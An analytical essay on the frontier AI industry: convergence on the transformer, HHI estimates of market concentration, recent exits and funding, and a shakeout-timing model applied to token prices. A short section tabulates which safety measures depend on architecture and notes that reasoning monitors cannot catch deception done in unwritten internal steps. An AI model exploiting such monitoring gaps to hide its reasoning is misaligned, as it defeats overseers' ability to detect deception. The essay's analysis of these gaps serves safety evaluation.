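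*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) takes the opposite view, treating the transformer as a new paradigm in a limited version of Thomas Kuhn's sense, a shared framework within which a field does its work. Its argument is based on how transformers process information, so it supports the idea of a common core but doesn't show that the market will stay with it. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares actual models and reaches a compatible result, finding recent ones surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2 from 2019.

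### Bets on something else

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to pursue a different approach. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) explains that LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting a compressed description of what is missing from a scene, rather than every pixel. The hope is that a model trained this way will learn how the physical world behaves and ignore irrelevant detail.

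If LeCun's approach succeeds, it might not replace the transformer, since I-JEPA, an early version for images, used transformers. It would replace the practice of pretraining a model to predict the next token. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, also changes only part of the current design. It uses the same underlying network as Gemma 4 but refines many tokens together instead of generating them one at a time, and it can produce more than 1,000 tokens a second on a single chip.

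Today's designs could still be completely replaced. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras, each a long quiet period that ended in a sudden shift. The boundaries between eras are partly a matter of taste, but the field has clearly abandoned established methods before, most recently recurrent networks.

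The technology might also settle before business models do. *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem, 2023) combined theories from several fields and concluded that a dominant design for AI would involve business models as well as technology. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that Amazon, Microsoft or Google could easily follow the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, the way companies sell AI could change considerably while the underlying network stays the same. Such a change would affect most safety tests less than a new way of training or reasoning would.

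### Which safety tests would expire

A safety measure depends on the architecture if it requires inspecting the model's internals or assumes the model is built in a particular way. Measures based only on results are much more durable when architectures change.

| Safety measure | What it relies on | Design change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Someone noticing the harm | None |
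| Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking a practice network | Setting a task and scoring the result | None in the network, but new kinds of product need new tasks |
| Tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests | A user asking and a model answering | Agents that act through tools |
| Thresholds based on training operations | More training operations meaning more capability | Sparser networks, or more reasoning at run time |
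| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model doing its reasoning in readable text | Looped networks that do more of the work internally |
| Tools that trace attention | Attention layers | Layers with a running memory |

Mixture-of-experts designs show how much compute thresholds depend on architecture, even though the thresholds look neutral because they count only arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10^24, operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 9 × 10^25.

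The first figure is about a thirty-fifth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, and the second is just below it. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on an earlier model, but adding that model's pretraining would still leave the total far below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 matched the leading closed models on the company's own benchmarks when it came out in January 2026. A compute threshold can therefore cover one design but miss another of similar ability. California's separate revenue test doesn't have this problem, because a company's sales don't depend on how many experts its model uses.

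Monitoring of written reasoning is more fragile, because a new design could make it useless without making the model less capable. A monitor can't check for signs of deception in steps that the model never writes down. Tools that trace attention are already losing some coverage. In a hybrid with three running-memory layers for every attention layer, they cover only a quarter of the layers that pass information between tokens.

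A shared architecture makes testing easier, because a method that works on one transformer has a good chance of working on another. But *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that models with the same basic structure can have the same blind spots, and that a weakness can spread to the many products built on them. Comparing transformers with each other may not reveal a fault they share. Tests on real tasks, with independently checkable results, are more likely to find it.

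## How concentrated frontier AI is

A count of firms does not show whether one of them makes nearly everything. For that, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is then

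40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The result here is 3.3, so this market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms. Because the index squares each firm's market share, large firms get most of the weight. The largest firm contributes more than half of the total, and the smallest contributes a thirtieth.

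American competition agencies use the HHI to screen mergers. Between 2010 and 2023, they called a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500. Their 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800. Quillian and Nabili (2025) explain in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* that this restored the threshold in force before 2010. According to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, both agencies have since said they will keep the 2023 guidelines.

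### Estimates from 490 to 8,100

Published figures for AI differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Du (2026) provides the longest series in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which estimates that the HHI of the market for using language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each stage of the industry, from the use of models back to advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports shares of business spending on models, which can be used to calculate a minimum HHI.

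| What the figure measures | Source | Basis of the shares | HHI | Equal firms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of language models, early 2026 | Du | Estimates from indirect evidence | 2,086 | 4.8 | No data on actual sales |
| Business spending on models, 2025 | *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* | Estimated spending | At least 2,770 | At most 3.6 | Leaves out consumers |
| Use through OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Akimitsu | Tokens processed | About 1,150 | 8.7 | One platform on one day |
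| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Akimitsu | Number of models | About 490 | 20 | A model nobody uses counts as much as a popular one |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Akimitsu | Revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue is a rough guide to AI computing capacity |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | Akimitsu | Analysts' estimate of the leader's share | 8,100 | 1.2 | Not an audited figure |

Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34%, and that the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95% to 81%. The evidence for these estimates is thin. Du used OpenRouter's prices for 318 models, the research group Epoch AI's database of 3,237 models and 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. None of these sources shows how much each company sold, so Du had to estimate market shares indirectly.

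OpenAI contributed 4,225 of the 4,558 points in 2023 and 1,156 of the 2,086 in 2026. Its contribution fell by 3,069 points, while the other companies' combined contribution rose by about 600. The whole decline therefore depends on how accurately Du estimated OpenAI's share.

Du concluded that the market had gone from highly to moderately concentrated and that antitrust action had become less urgent. Du based this on the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated at every point in the series.

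Concentration in business spending seems to have changed even less. In 2025, Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,770, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144 points. In 2023, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives at least 2,693. The leader changed, but the market may have been about as concentrated in 2025 as in 2023. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published these percentages in 2025, so they deserve some caution.

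Akimitsu's low score of 490 comes from counting releases. Epoch AI's list includes 164 frontier models for 2025 alone, a much looser use of "frontier" than one limited to companies at or near the highest capability. The score is good evidence that many organisations can train a serious model, but it doesn't show that many customers use those models.

The same list looks very different by country, with Chinese organisations releasing 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. The country-level index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, roughly what two countries with equal shares would produce. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July.

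### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

The figure of about 1,150 for model use is the most likely to suggest a healthy, competitive market. On the day Akimitsu measured, the largest company had 19% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, and every other company had less than 16%. Akimitsu left out the squared shares of companies too small for OpenRouter to list separately, so the true figure for the platform is slightly higher.

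OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as application developers who want the option to switch between models. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own consumer products. Because OpenRouter's customers are the most willing to switch, the data probably make the market look more open than it is.

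The platform also carries only a modest part of all use. It processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026 (Asplund 2026, *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*). Google's API alone handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), or about 46 trillion a day, some fifteen times as many.

Spending gives a similar picture. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates the platform's annualized revenue at $140 million in July 2026. OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what customers spend, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, so customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it. By comparison, businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025.

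A newer estimate, Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), implies that OpenRouter was handling about 37 trillion tokens a day on 27 November. That would be a twelvefold rise in about five months, which is possible but needs confirmation from another source.

Even on OpenRouter, companies rank differently by tokens than by revenue. Suppose one company sells 90 million tokens at 50 cents per million and another sells 10 million at $10 per million. The first takes in $45 and the second $100, so the company with a tenth of the tokens has 69% of the revenue. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that token shares undercount the premium sellers, whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more.

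Vantage's November figures show the same effect. DeepSeek processed 16.7% of the tokens and OpenAI 4.9%, but OpenAI earned the most, an estimated $6.66 million a day. Each share is credited to the company that runs the model, which is not always its developer. Since only a few developers sell at premium prices, an HHI based on revenue would probably be higher than one based on tokens.

### Use spreads out, but do the supply links?

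OpenRouter's data could still show the direction of change if its customers stayed broadly the same. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used daily token shares to calculate how many equal-sized developers would give the same concentration. That number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, which means the HHI fell to a little over a third of its starting value. OpenRouter's software, rather than the customer, chose the model for some of this traffic.

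Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, studied deals between companies. They started from 36 developers of large models, searched the web for news and press releases about them, and used a language model to extract investments, supply agreements, partnerships and similar links. After cleaning, the network had 4,520 organisations. They then treated each company's share of the links as a market share.

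The best-connected 10% of companies had about 80% of all links and 85% of those involving models. On the usual 10,000-point scale, the HHI was 540 for computing hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. These scores look low because thousands of small companies each have a few links. They are not comparable with the scores in the table above, because a press release about a small pilot project counts as much as one about a supercomputer. Cen and colleagues expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration.

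They also conclude that the network is becoming more concentrated, but only some of their measures support this. The share held by the top 10% has trended upward since 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all companies have equally many links and 1 when one company has them all. But the number of equal companies has also trended upward, which means that the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many newcomers arrive with one or two links each, because they make the network more unequal without giving the leaders a larger share of the total. The evidence that supply links are concentrating is therefore weaker than the evidence that use on OpenRouter is spreading.

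### Why costs favour a few companies

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Du's data put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million. That comes to $3.40 per million tokens if customers use the model for 100 trillion tokens, and 34 cents if they use it for 1,000 trillion. Google's programming interface processes 1,000 trillion tokens in about three weeks, but a small company might never reach that volume. Large firms have the same advantage in Klepper's model, where they spread the cost of an improvement, such as a better way to make tyres, over more output.

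The cost of entry varies widely. Du puts the cost of training DeepSeek V3 at $5.4 million, a sixty-third of the figure for GPT-4.5. Chinese and American developers paid about the same per arithmetic operation on average, but DeepSeek V3 needed less than a hundredth as many operations as GPT-4.5. Du attributes this to DeepSeek V3's mixture-of-experts design. GPT-4.5 was also a much larger model, so the gap does not measure the cost of reaching equal ability. Such figures also usually cover only the final training run, leaving out salaries and failed experiments.

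In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers but expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration. Economies of scope arise when making several products together is cheaper than making them separately. One general-purpose model can write software, translate contracts and answer customers' questions, so a company that has trained it for one market can enter the next at little extra cost. A specialist would have to recover its training costs from one market alone.

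Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning one developer's lead could bring in revenue, data and staff that widen the lead further. Sutton's argument about research budgets implies that even a fast-growing market may not support more frontier developers if customers insist on the best model.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, also predict a concentrated market, but for a different reason. In their view, ideas about how to build models leak easily, so a clever design gives little lasting protection. Rivals also need computing power, data and access to customers, which are much harder to copy, and they think the companies that already have these can confine newcomers to minor roles.

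Google has most of these assets itself. It trains frontier models, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power. Business demand for AI drove Google Cloud's revenue up 103% in a year, to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Other developers have relied on partners. Cen and colleagues' dataset includes Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI.

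These partnerships can help competition as well as harm it. Without them, fewer young companies could have paid for frontier training. But a cloud company that also sells its own models has a reason to give rivals worse terms, and a developer that depends on one supplier has little power to refuse them. The ties have loosened in at least one important case, since OpenAI's models are now available through Google Cloud as well as Microsoft.

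Developers have far less choice further back in the supply chain. Akimitsu reports that TSMC does about 90% of advanced chip packaging, which by itself accounts for the HHI score of 8,100. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, which gives that market an HHI of 4,174. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

These suppliers need not favour any particular developer. They affect concentration among developers mainly when chips are scarce. When they are, a company with a large, long-term order is likely to get its chips before a newcomer does. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities can do little about this part of the industry because many of the dominant companies are abroad.

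### Why rivals can still catch up

None of these forces has given one developer a secure lead. Raman and colleagues used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. Under the usual rating formula, a model 100 points behind the leader wins about 36% of comparisons against it.

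Developers also improved most where they were weakest. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next release gained an extra 4.8 points in that category. The pattern held for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to test. It is consistent with fast imitation and supports the view of Azoulay and co-authors that ideas leak. But votes on short answers may miss large differences in performance on long, difficult tasks, for which developers can charge the most.

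Switching between developers' models is technically easy because their programming interfaces are similar, but most businesses don't do it. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11% of business teams changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a company they already used. Businesses tend to add a second developer rather than drop the first, so a new developer can still win part of a customer's work without replacing another.

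Low prices alone win fewer customers than one might expect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. This compares different models, and the cheaper ones were often less capable, so it probably understates how much a model's use would rise if its price fell. Still, the study found that customers kept using closed models for high-value work and used open models for high-volume tasks of lower value.

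This division limits how much competition the open models provide. Chinese open models made up more than half of OpenRouter's use by July 2026, Asplund reports, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Azoulay and co-authors suggested that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to hurt its rivals. Chinese developers have partly filled that role. They put pressure on the price of routine work, but OpenAI can still earn more on OpenRouter from far fewer tokens.

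Specialisation could also keep more developers in business, as it did for makers of different kinds of laser. Raman and colleagues found some lasting differences between developers, with models from Google and Meta, for instance, relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. But these differences grew at first and then shrank, so specialisation is not giving developers much more protection from competition.

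### Before the shakeout, or concentrated from the start?

The HHI is a poor way to detect a shakeout. If four firms each have 20% of a market and a hundred tiny firms share the rest equally, the index is 1,604. If all the tiny firms close and the four leaders divide their customers equally, it rises to 2,500. The market has lost 96% of its producers, but the index has moved only from the equivalent of about six equal firms to four. The index can even fall while dozens of small firms fail, if the market leader loses share to its main rivals.

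High concentration in 2023 is consistent with an ordinary life cycle, because in Gort and Klepper's scheme an industry starts with one or a few producers and others then join. The fall in OpenAI's share fits that pattern well, but the small number of companies that have reached the top does not. The American car industry had 272 producers at its peak, by Klepper's count. In AI, the four largest companies still had 81% of use in early 2026, on Du's estimates, and three companies received 88% of business spending in 2025.

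Frontier AI is therefore better described as an industry that was concentrated from the start and has become somewhat less so. It once had one dominant company and now has a handful of strong ones. The cost of training makes it unlikely that they will become as numerous as the early car makers were.

Model development as a whole looks much more like an industry before its shakeout. LM Arena's ratings covered 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the releases in Akimitsu's count are as concentrated as if twenty developers had each made the same number. Most developers have small market shares and would find it hard to match the leaders' research spending. If Klepper's mechanism applies to AI, these companies are the most likely to leave the industry.

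A regulator concerned only with frontier developers therefore does not need to wait for a shakeout, because there are already few enough of them to regulate. A rule for everyone who releases a capable model would have to cover dozens of organisations, and in 2025 nearly half of the models on Epoch AI's list came from China.

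## Whether the shakeout in AI has begun

A shakeout in AI would mean several years in which more developers left the industry than entered it while AI use kept growing. News of closures alone isn't enough to establish a shakeout, because heavy exit often comes with heavy entry. In *Entry and Exit Echoes*, Jovanovic and Tse (2009) searched Agarwal's data for years in which an unusual number of firms entered or left an industry. Of the 31 products they could test, seven had at least one year with a surge in both entry and exit. If entry and exit were unrelated, a result at least that strong would occur about 2% of the time.

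The answer also depends on what counts as an exit. Gort and Klepper recorded an exit when a firm stopped making the product, even if it went on making other things. By the same rule, an AI company exits when it stops training its own models, even if it still sells software that runs on another company's models.

### Falling share prices

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026), the tech-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

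A fall in share prices means investors expect lower profits or want a higher return for the risk, but it doesn't remove any producers. Firms can also leave the market during a boom, as several AI start-ups did in 2024 and 2025.

A slump could still push firms out by making it harder for them to raise money, but there is little evidence of this from past industries. Jovanovic and Tse found no significant link between American recession years and surges of firms leaving an industry. AI developers may be more exposed than the manufacturers in that study, because many of them need investors to cover their losses.

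### Who has joined

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) provides the best count of new developers, based on a Stanford catalogue of 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025. No more than two organisations a year published their first model before 2021, but 95 did in 2023. The cumulative number of developers passed 110 that year and 150 in 2024, which implies roughly 40 newcomers in 2024, fewer than half as many as the year before.

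A running total can't show a shakeout, because it still includes organisations that have given up. Cebrian and colleagues also counted the producers active in each year, and that number fell slightly in 2024. This fall is the closest thing to direct evidence that net entry has turned negative, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one year, and a developer that spent 2024 training a model for release in 2025 would look as if it had left.

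Some newcomers now start with a great deal of money. In December 2026, Discovery Loop, founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and other former senior Google employees, raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. It had hired 43 people. It wants to speed up scientific research with AI, so it may never compete with general-purpose chatbots. Still, investors would have little reason to back it if they expected the existing leaders to dominate every AI market.

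### Who has left

In the 16 months from March 2024, large technology companies hired the founders or much of the team from each of five AI start-ups and licensed the start-ups' technology, without buying the companies. The blog post *Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* (2026) lists the five as Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Covariant and Windsurf, and says that such deals avoid antitrust review. A count of firms would miss these exits because the start-ups continue to exist on paper. Covariant made AI for robots and Windsurf made a coding tool, so only the other three deals bear directly on the number of companies making language models.

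AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer founded in 2017, is a clearer case. It raised about $336 million, and its 2021 model was a serious competitor to OpenAI's GPT-3. In May 2026, after sale talks with two companies had failed, it stopped selling models and laid off 60% of its staff (Globes, *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, 2026). According to Calcalist, AI21 had concluded that model sales alone were not a sustainable enough source of revenue. The company still operates, selling Maestro, a system that finds the best combination of models and tools for a task, but by Gort and Klepper's rule it has left the model business.

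Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, so competition was not its only problem. In early December, it said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform and that the service would continue, subject to court approval.

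| Company | What happened | Did it leave the model business? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Core team joined Microsoft, March 2024 | Probably |
| Adept | Founders and about 80% of the team joined Amazon, June 2024 | Probably |
| 01.AI (China) | Stopped pretraining in March 2025 and now adapts DeepSeek's models | Yes |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Announced a merger in April 2026 | Two developers become one |
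| AI21 Labs | Stopped selling models in May 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon | Dropped most of its Nova models in July 2026 | No |
| Character.AI | Went bankrupt in October 2026 and found a buyer | Unclear |

The table includes Amazon because a company can cut its range of models without leaving the industry. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon withdrew several models to focus on one frontier model.

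Such cases suggest that a company can't survive by selling a model that customers can match more cheaply elsewhere. *Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* draws a broader conclusion, that a company can no longer survive by selling access to models alone. Its strongest evidence is that GPT-4 cost about $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, while a comparable model cost about 30 cents by late 2025. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling businesses access to its models, according to Huxiu's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了* (2026).

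The shakeout may be further along in China. Huxiu describes a "war of a hundred models" over the past three years in which many companies dropped out, but doesn't say how many. API prices for Chinese models have fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Yet the developer Zhipu raised its prices by 101% in the first half of 2026, and its customers still used 40 times as many tokens. One would expect the stronger sellers to raise prices late in a shakeout, after a price war, but one company's success is weak evidence that this is happening.

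Many AI applications have closed too. *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (象先志, 2026) cites a directory that listed 1,895 discontinued AI tools by 20 November 2026. That figure counts products rather than companies, and includes some that merged or changed their names. Meanwhile, downloads of generative AI apps doubled in 2025 to 3.8 billion. Demand for AI is clearly growing, but the number of producers remains uncertain.

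### The financial strain of autumn 2026

Even the largest developers are losing money. Huxiu puts OpenAI's operating loss at $12.3 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. That is about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion, so Anthropic will struggle to meet these commitments if its revenue stops growing.

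Borrowing spreads the risk beyond the developers. West (2026) testified to the US Senate in June that large technology companies had for years paid for AI infrastructure out of revenue, but that the industry now relied increasingly on complex and opaque finance. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

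*After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper from March, describes the problem as trillions of dollars of investment resting on tens of billions in revenue. That revenue figure is already out of date, since Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, argues instead that companies using similar methods and data can't keep a lead, so price wars eat up their profits. Anthropic's profitable quarter shows that this is not inevitable, but its return to a loss suggests that the pressure Marcus describes is real.

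None of this amounts to a shakeout as long as investors keep funding AI developers. But it raises the possibility that a large developer will run out of money before a small one with low costs. Klepper's theory would not predict that, because it holds that size protects a firm.

### Would a crash make the largest firms larger?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, warned in November that a railway-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first (Wheeler, 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*).

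The railway history fits the warning. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 set off a crash that bankrupted more than a hundred American railways and led to a five-year depression. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of railway mileage, as Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports, and J.P. Morgan's syndicate had reorganised bankrupt lines. This consolidation took about thirty years, however, so the crash of 1873 can't have been its only cause.

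Wheeler's argument is plausible for AI because several likely buyers have other large businesses. Google and Amazon could keep buying when companies that depend on investors' money could not. Both have already hired the staff of smaller rivals without waiting for a crash.

But a failed AI developer may be worth much less than a failed railway. Track laid in 1870 could still carry trains in 1900, whereas a model from 2023 is nearly worthless today. AI21 tried to sell itself and couldn't. Anthropic cancelled its $6 billion purchase of the start-up Decart after examining the company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart*. In a crash, some developers might close without finding a buyer. The survivors could still pick up their customers and staff, so the market might end up as concentrated as if the survivors had bought them.

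Assets left over from a crash could make it easier for new developers to enter the market, whereas Wheeler's scenario allows for little new entry. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could survive a crash and give later companies something to build on. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud.

### When a shakeout would be due

Jovanovic and Tse's theory offers a way to estimate when a shakeout will happen. They point out that a company usually can't recover what it paid for equipment by leaving an industry, so it may stay in a business it would no longer choose to enter. When the equipment needs replacing, the company has to decide whether to spend the money again. By then, some firms can no longer adopt the latest technology cheaply, so they leave. If many firms bought their first equipment at about the same time, many of them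 face this decision together, which causes a shakeout.

Faster technical progress brings the decision forward because it makes old equipment uncompetitive sooner. In the model, two conditions determine the date. A firm runs a machine until its earnings fall to the cost of running it, and the machine's profits over its whole life, discounted at the rate of interest, just repay its purchase price. Together they give

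((r + c)/c) × (r + g) = g·e^(−rT) + r·e^(gT)

Here T is the number of years until the first equipment needs replacing, r is the interest rate, and c is the yearly cost of running a machine as a fraction of its purchase price. The rate of technical progress, g, is also the rate at which the product's price falls. The constant e is about 2.718.

With r = 0.05, c = 0.1 and slow progress (g = 0.05), the left side is 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The right side grows with T and reaches 0.15 when T is about 19 years. A $1,000 machine that costs $100 a year to run would at first earn about $262 a year. Its earnings would shrink as the product's price fell, reaching $100 in year 19.

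With g = 0.63, the left side is 1.5 × 0.68 = 1.02, and T is only about 3.6 years. The same machine would need an initial earning rate of $989 a year to recover its price before newer machines made it obsolete.

### The evidence from eight industries

Jovanovic and Tse first tested the theory on the eight products for which Gort and Klepper had recorded both prices and the start of a shakeout. They set r at 0.07 and estimated that a c of about 0.05 fitted the data best. The last column below gives the solution to the equation with those values.

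| Product | Yearly rate of price fall (g) | Years to shakeout | Years the equation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 0.57 | 7 | 5 |
| Fluorescent lamps | 0.21 | 2 | 10 |
| DDT | 0.20 | 12 | 10 |
| Styrene | 0.06 | 31 | 24 |
| Televisions | 0.05 | 33 | 28 |
| Electric shavers | 0.05 | 8 | 28 |
| Zippers | 0.04 | 63 | 33 |
| Phonograph records | 0.03 | 36 | 41 |

The three products with the fastest price falls all had shakeouts within 12 years, and the equation's prediction is within seven years of the actual timing for five of the eight products. But the equation is unreliable for any single industry. Prices of shavers and zippers fell at nearly the same rate, yet one shakeout came after 8 years and the other after 63.

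The dates also depend on when one starts counting. Gort and Klepper dated television from 1929, although commercial sales took off only after the Second World War. When Jovanovic and Tse counted instead from the take-off in entry to the middle of the shakeout, the time for televisions fell from 33 years to 8. This definition also let them add eight more products, and those whose prices fell faster still tended to have earlier shakeouts. Streptomycin was a clear exception, since its price fell at a rate of 0.31 a year but its shakeout took 22 years to arrive.

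Airlines provide more direct evidence that old equipment leads to exit. Between 1960 and 2003, American airlines that went out of business had planes that averaged 17 years old, compared with 10.4 years for those that survived. The gap was smaller worldwide, at 13.7 years against 9.8. Old planes may partly be a symptom of financial trouble, since struggling airlines put off buying new ones.

### Applying the equation to token prices

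Du calculated how fast the price of using language models had fallen in three price ranges. In the lowest range, below 50 cents per million input tokens, prices halved about every 13 months (g = 0.63). Prices in the middle range fell more slowly, for example from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Prices in the highest range showed almost no steady trend, because each new ability brought a new high price, such as $75 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

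The table below applies the equation with r = 0.05 and c = 0.1, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its last row uses Du's estimate that the cost of a given quality of output fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025.

| Price series | g | T in years | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive models | 0.19 | 8.0 | Late 2030 |
| Middle range | 0.45 | 4.6 | Mid-2027 |
| Cheapest models | 0.63 | 3.6 | Mid-2026 |
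| Output of equal quality | 1.8 | 1.7 | Mid-2024 |

The last row arguably follows the theory most closely, because the theory assumes that the product never changes. It would put the shakeout in the year when the number of active producers dipped and the first staff-and-licence deals took place. The match is striking, but g = 1.8 is more than three times the fastest rate among the eight industries, far outside the range on which anyone has tested the equation.

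Other reasonable choices also move the date. With Jovanovic and Tse's own values for r and c, the wait for the cheapest models is 4.5 years instead of 3.6, which puts the date in mid-2027. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, moves every date two and a half years earlier.

The theory also assumes steady progress, but Du's figures are uneven. The statistical break in prices came in May 2024, when GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level ability to $5 and DeepSeek offered a model for 14 cents. Du's productivity index, which compares quality with price, rose about fourfold during 2024 and then only 3.5% over the following year.

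Even if the date were right, an early shakeout might be small. In the model, firms randomly lose the ability to adopt new technology, so the longer it takes for their equipment to need replacing, the more firms have lost that ability. If 10% of the firms that still had it lost it each year, about 85% of the firms due to replace their equipment would leave after 19 years, but only about 30% after 3.6 years. A 30% fall would be well short of the collapses in cars and tyres. However, rapid progress might also make firms lose the ability faster.

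### Progress in software

The main objection to applying this theory to AI is that a factory in the model can become more productive only by buying newer machines. But Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in the cost of running language models to software and model design, and −0.9% to chips. The first figure can exceed 100% because other inputs slightly raised costs. It is also a residual, the part that Du's measured inputs couldn't explain, so it may include more than software.

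A company can often install better software on the chips it already has. It can then keep up with falling prices without replacing its equipment, and it never reaches the point at which it would leave under the theory. If only progress in chips counts, and chips halve the cost of computing every two years, g is 0.35 and the wait is about 5.5 years. If chips contribute nothing, as Du's figure implies, the equation gives no date.

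One could answer that the trained model is the equipment that matters in AI. A developer usually can't add a new architecture to an old model, so it has to pay for another round of training or fall behind. AI21 faced this choice as rivals' models improved, and 01.AI decided to use DeepSeek's models instead. This version keeps the theory's central idea that firms leave when they have to pay again to stay in.

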